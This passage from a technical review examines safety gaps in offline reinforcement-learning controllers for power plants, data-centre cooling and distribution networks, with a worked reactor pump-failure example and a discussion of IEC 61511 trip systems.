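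The researchers used one to two years of data from each plant, with more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. They merged related channels, which left 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions, and resampled the data at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds. This typically gave one to two million records. If merging means averaging, it can hide a fault. For example, a furnace at 1,100 °C on one side and 1,300 °C on the other would appear in the data as a normal 1,200 °C.

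They left out older data because equipment wears and changes. That is a sound reason, but two years of records have about a 67 percent chance of missing a fault that occurs on average once in five years. They don't say whether they also removed start-ups, shutdowns or trips.

To supplement the records, the team trained a simulator on them and filtered its output. The first filter adds small random changes to a simulated state and action, and rejects the transition if the predictions vary too much. The second estimates how common the state and action are in the real data. If this density p is below a threshold l, the reward r becomes

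r / (1 + κ(l − p))

With κ = 5, the value used in the team's benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward but leaves the predicted cost unchanged. If the simulator was trained on data with few upsets and wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is safe, this formula doesn't correct the cost. The first filter won't catch the error either if the wrong prediction is stable.

In six reported tests at two of the plants, peak efficiency gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points, reached within about an hour. The team estimates that a gain of half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests were before-and-after comparisons at set loads, and the longest lasted about two hours. None covered a failed coal mill, a trip or a rapid change of load.

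Operators make every adjustment themselves, so they can override DeepThermal by ignoring its recommendations. The screen shows a recommendation in red when it differs greatly from the current setting. This could mislead operators during an upset, because the screen may mark a correct emergency adjustment as a large error if the policy never learned it. A check for unfamiliar states, like the one described earlier, could hide the recommendations at such times.

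### Cooling data centres and buildings

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that controlled equipment directly. It ran for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data centre. Every five minutes, the policy set the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units. It used 14 to 21 percent less cooling energy per unit of server energy than the existing controllers, and the air supplied to the servers stayed below the 25 °C limit.

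The researchers seem to have removed very little data. One room's dataset held about 180,000 samples from 20 months, slightly more than the number of five-minute intervals in that period (about 175,000). The records still covered a narrow range of operation because the old controllers rarely varied some of the fan speeds.

The data centre's operator first let the policy control four cooling units per room, then six, then all ten or eleven. In the early stages, the conventional controllers on the other units could compensate for the policy's mistakes. When the load on a server rack fell and rose sharply in one test, the policy adjusted its cooling unit while a conventional controller barely reacted. The researchers report no test with a failed cooling unit and describe no automatic return to the conventional controllers.

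Their method of smoothing commands, which averages the policy's latest five outputs, would slow the response to such a failure. Suppose a unit fails and the policy immediately raises its output for a neighbouring fan from 60 to 100 percent. The fan gets commands of 68, 76, 84, 92 and 100 percent, and reaches full speed only after 20 minutes, which may be too late in a densely loaded room.

The team also compared learning methods on a small test installation with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C. Conservative Q-learning used little energy but let the air get too warm, so a comparison based on energy use alone would have favoured an unsafe policy. The team's own method stayed within the limit.

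*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of data cleaning and overrides. The controller saved about 9 and 13 percent of energy at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. It retrained daily on new data, so it was not purely offline.

The team found missing readings, stuck sensors, sudden jumps and impossible values. They repaired what they could and dropped the rest. A much larger filter removed all the data from the old rule-based controller, about ten times as much as the new controller had produced. The old controller had acted so consistently that the model couldn't learn what some actions did. For example, it didn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The filter addressed this problem, but it may also have removed records of seasons and faults that the newer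 data lacked.

A filter that deletes sudden jumps could remove the evidence that a sensor was corrected. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor used to check the limit of 45 °F, so the controller learned to request 47 °F to get water at 45 °F. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same request would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit.

The rule-based controller remained the default. The system returned control to it if the learned controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, and people could also switch the learned controller off. Only a person could switch it back on.

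The researchers excluded the two hours after every change of controller from the energy comparison, so that one controller's effects didn't count towards the other's results. A safety analysis should include those hours, because problems that began under one controller can continue after the switch.

These results come from a few sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work by Luo and colleagues as two live experiments rather than a broad rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms and that performance in the field has declined when conditions changed. Google's widely repeated figure of a 40 percent cut in cooling energy dates from 2016, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes criticism that the figure lacked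 peer review and could not be reproduced.

Some newer projects test a policy's decisions before applying them. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks policies in a continuously updated simulation and then submits them to experts for approval. The system saved up to 4.09 percent in a real data centre, but its simulation check covers a pump failure only if the simulation can reproduce one. *LC-Opt* (2025) describes a planned "shadow mode", in which a policy receives live readings but its decisions are only logged. If a pump fails then, engineers can see the policy's first response without the risk of applying it, but not what would have happened next.

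### Switching in power networks

The evidence from power distribution is weaker because it comes from simulated networks. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Batch-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Distribution Network Reconfiguration*, trained a policy to reroute electricity each hour by closing one switch and opening another. The reward accounted for energy losses, the cost of switching and voltages outside their limits. On three test networks with real smart-meter data, the policy did better than the controller that had produced its training data.

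Cleaning such records is difficult because the reward depends on the total energy loss, which is the sum of readings from the whole network. With 1,000 meters that each report 99.9 percent of the time, all of them report in only about 37 percent of hours. Deleting incomplete hours would remove most of the data, and probably a larger share of storm hours because storms cut off meters.

The method also penalizes departures from past switching. If a policy always chooses an action that operators took with probability p, the penalty is proportional to −ln p, which is 2.3 for an action used 10 percent of the time and 6.9 for one used 0.1 percent of the time. Deleting storms from the data would make storm responses look even rarer and increase their penalty. The state contains power flows at each point, switch positions and the time, but no list of damaged lines, so the policy would have to infer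 a fallen line from its effects. In a real network, protective relays would disconnect the fault independently of the policy, but the policy could still choose a poor way to restore supply.

### A failed pump

Suppose a policy controls a heat-producing chemical reactor by setting the feed rate and the opening of a cooling valve every minute. Its training data contain only steady operation at about 150 °C, with a cooling flow near 100 cubic metres an hour and the valve half open. An alarm sounds at 160 °C, an independent trip system stops the feed at 170 °C, and the vessel is safe up to 185 °C.

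The cooling pump fails, and the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. The control software rejects the flow reading of zero as implausible and substitutes the last good value for five minutes. Luo and colleagues fill short gaps in a similar way.

| Minutes after failure | Temperature | Flow given to the policy | Policy's likely action | Other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 °C | 100 | none | none |
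| 2 | 154 °C | 100 | opens the valve to 70% | none |
| 5 | 160 °C | 0 | opens the valve fully | alarm alerts operators |
| 5 to 10 | 160 to 170 °C | 0 | unpredictable | operators may start a spare pump or cut the feed |
| 10 | 170 °C | 0 | no longer controls the feed | trip system stops the feed |

In the training data, opening the valve always cooled the reactor, but it has no effect without a pump. The policy needs to cut the feed instead, and the data contains no examples of anyone doing that in response to heat. Once the substitution ends, the flow reading is far outside the training data. If the flow normally had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, a reading of zero would be 50 standard deviations below the mean.

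A conventional controller that adjusts only the cooling valve would make the same mistake and probably also cause a trip. But it can't change the feed, and engineers can calculate its response in advance. Cold feed briefly lowers the temperature, so the learned policy may have learned to add more of it when the reactor warms up, which could be worse than leaving the feed unchanged.

The extra feed keeps reacting after the trip. Suppose the material normally in the reactor would raise the temperature by another 8 °C, to a peak of 178 °C. If the policy has doubled the amount of unreacted material, the rise could be about 16 °C, which would take the reactor to 186 °C. The trip system would have worked as intended, but its designers hadn't allowed for that much unreacted material.

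### What IEC 61511 protects against

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Such a system has its own sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve or switch that puts the plant in a safe state. The standard requires the system to be separate from the ordinary control system, unless an analysis shows that shared parts don't undermine the protection. It also requires regular testing and a target for how often the system may fail when needed.

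An independent trip system protects against a wrong command, a crashed computer or a policy with no useful training data. Filtering can't weaken the trip system, because the system doesn't learn from the data. But if the policy and the trip system share a temperature sensor, one stuck reading can disable both.

The protection also depends on how often the plant needs it. Suppose the trip system fails once in 200 demands. If operators and conventional controls let one upset reach it every ten years, the hazard occurs about once in 2,000 years. If the learned policy lets one through every year, the hazard occurs about once in 200 years, ten times as often, even though the trip system is just as reliable. Above one demand a year, the standard generally requires a different calculation based on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

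A policy optimized for efficiency may cause more trips by running the plant closer to its limits, where a small disturbance is enough to trigger one. Each trip can strain equipment through rapid cooling and reheating. The plant then has to restart, and the policy shouldn't control the restart if a filter removed start-ups from its training data.

Slow damage may never cause a trip. Running steel boiler tubes 10 °C hotter can roughly halve their life while every reading stays below its limit. A policy trained on one or two years of data may learn from the efficiency gain but not from the tube that bursts several years later.

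### Whether independent protection makes data gaps tolerable

Outside protection can arguably often make up for dangerous transitions missing from the training data. Plants already assume that ordinary controllers and operators will sometimes fail, and few controllers of any kind can handle every emergency. Learned policies need outside protection even when their data is excellent. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which includes most of the Q-value methods discussed here, as "none intrinsic". Collecting real examples of every dangerous failure would also be unacceptable.

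The argument is strongest when a quick shutdown is safe, the trip system covers the specific hazard, and the policy can adjust settings only within tested limits. It is weaker where stopping is harmful. Shutting down overheated servers protects the hardware but causes an outage. Zhang and colleagues report that nearly 20 percent of high-impact data-centre incidents cost more than $1 million. Disconnecting a power line may cut off a hospital.

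The argument also does not justify deleting upsets that the plant has already recorded, because the policy may learn from them to cut the feed before a trip is necessary. A plant that relies on independent protection should repeat its hazard analysis for every action the policy could take, including adding feed during a pump failure. After installation, it should record every alarm, trip and near-trip, and return to the old controller if they become more frequent than the analysis assumed.
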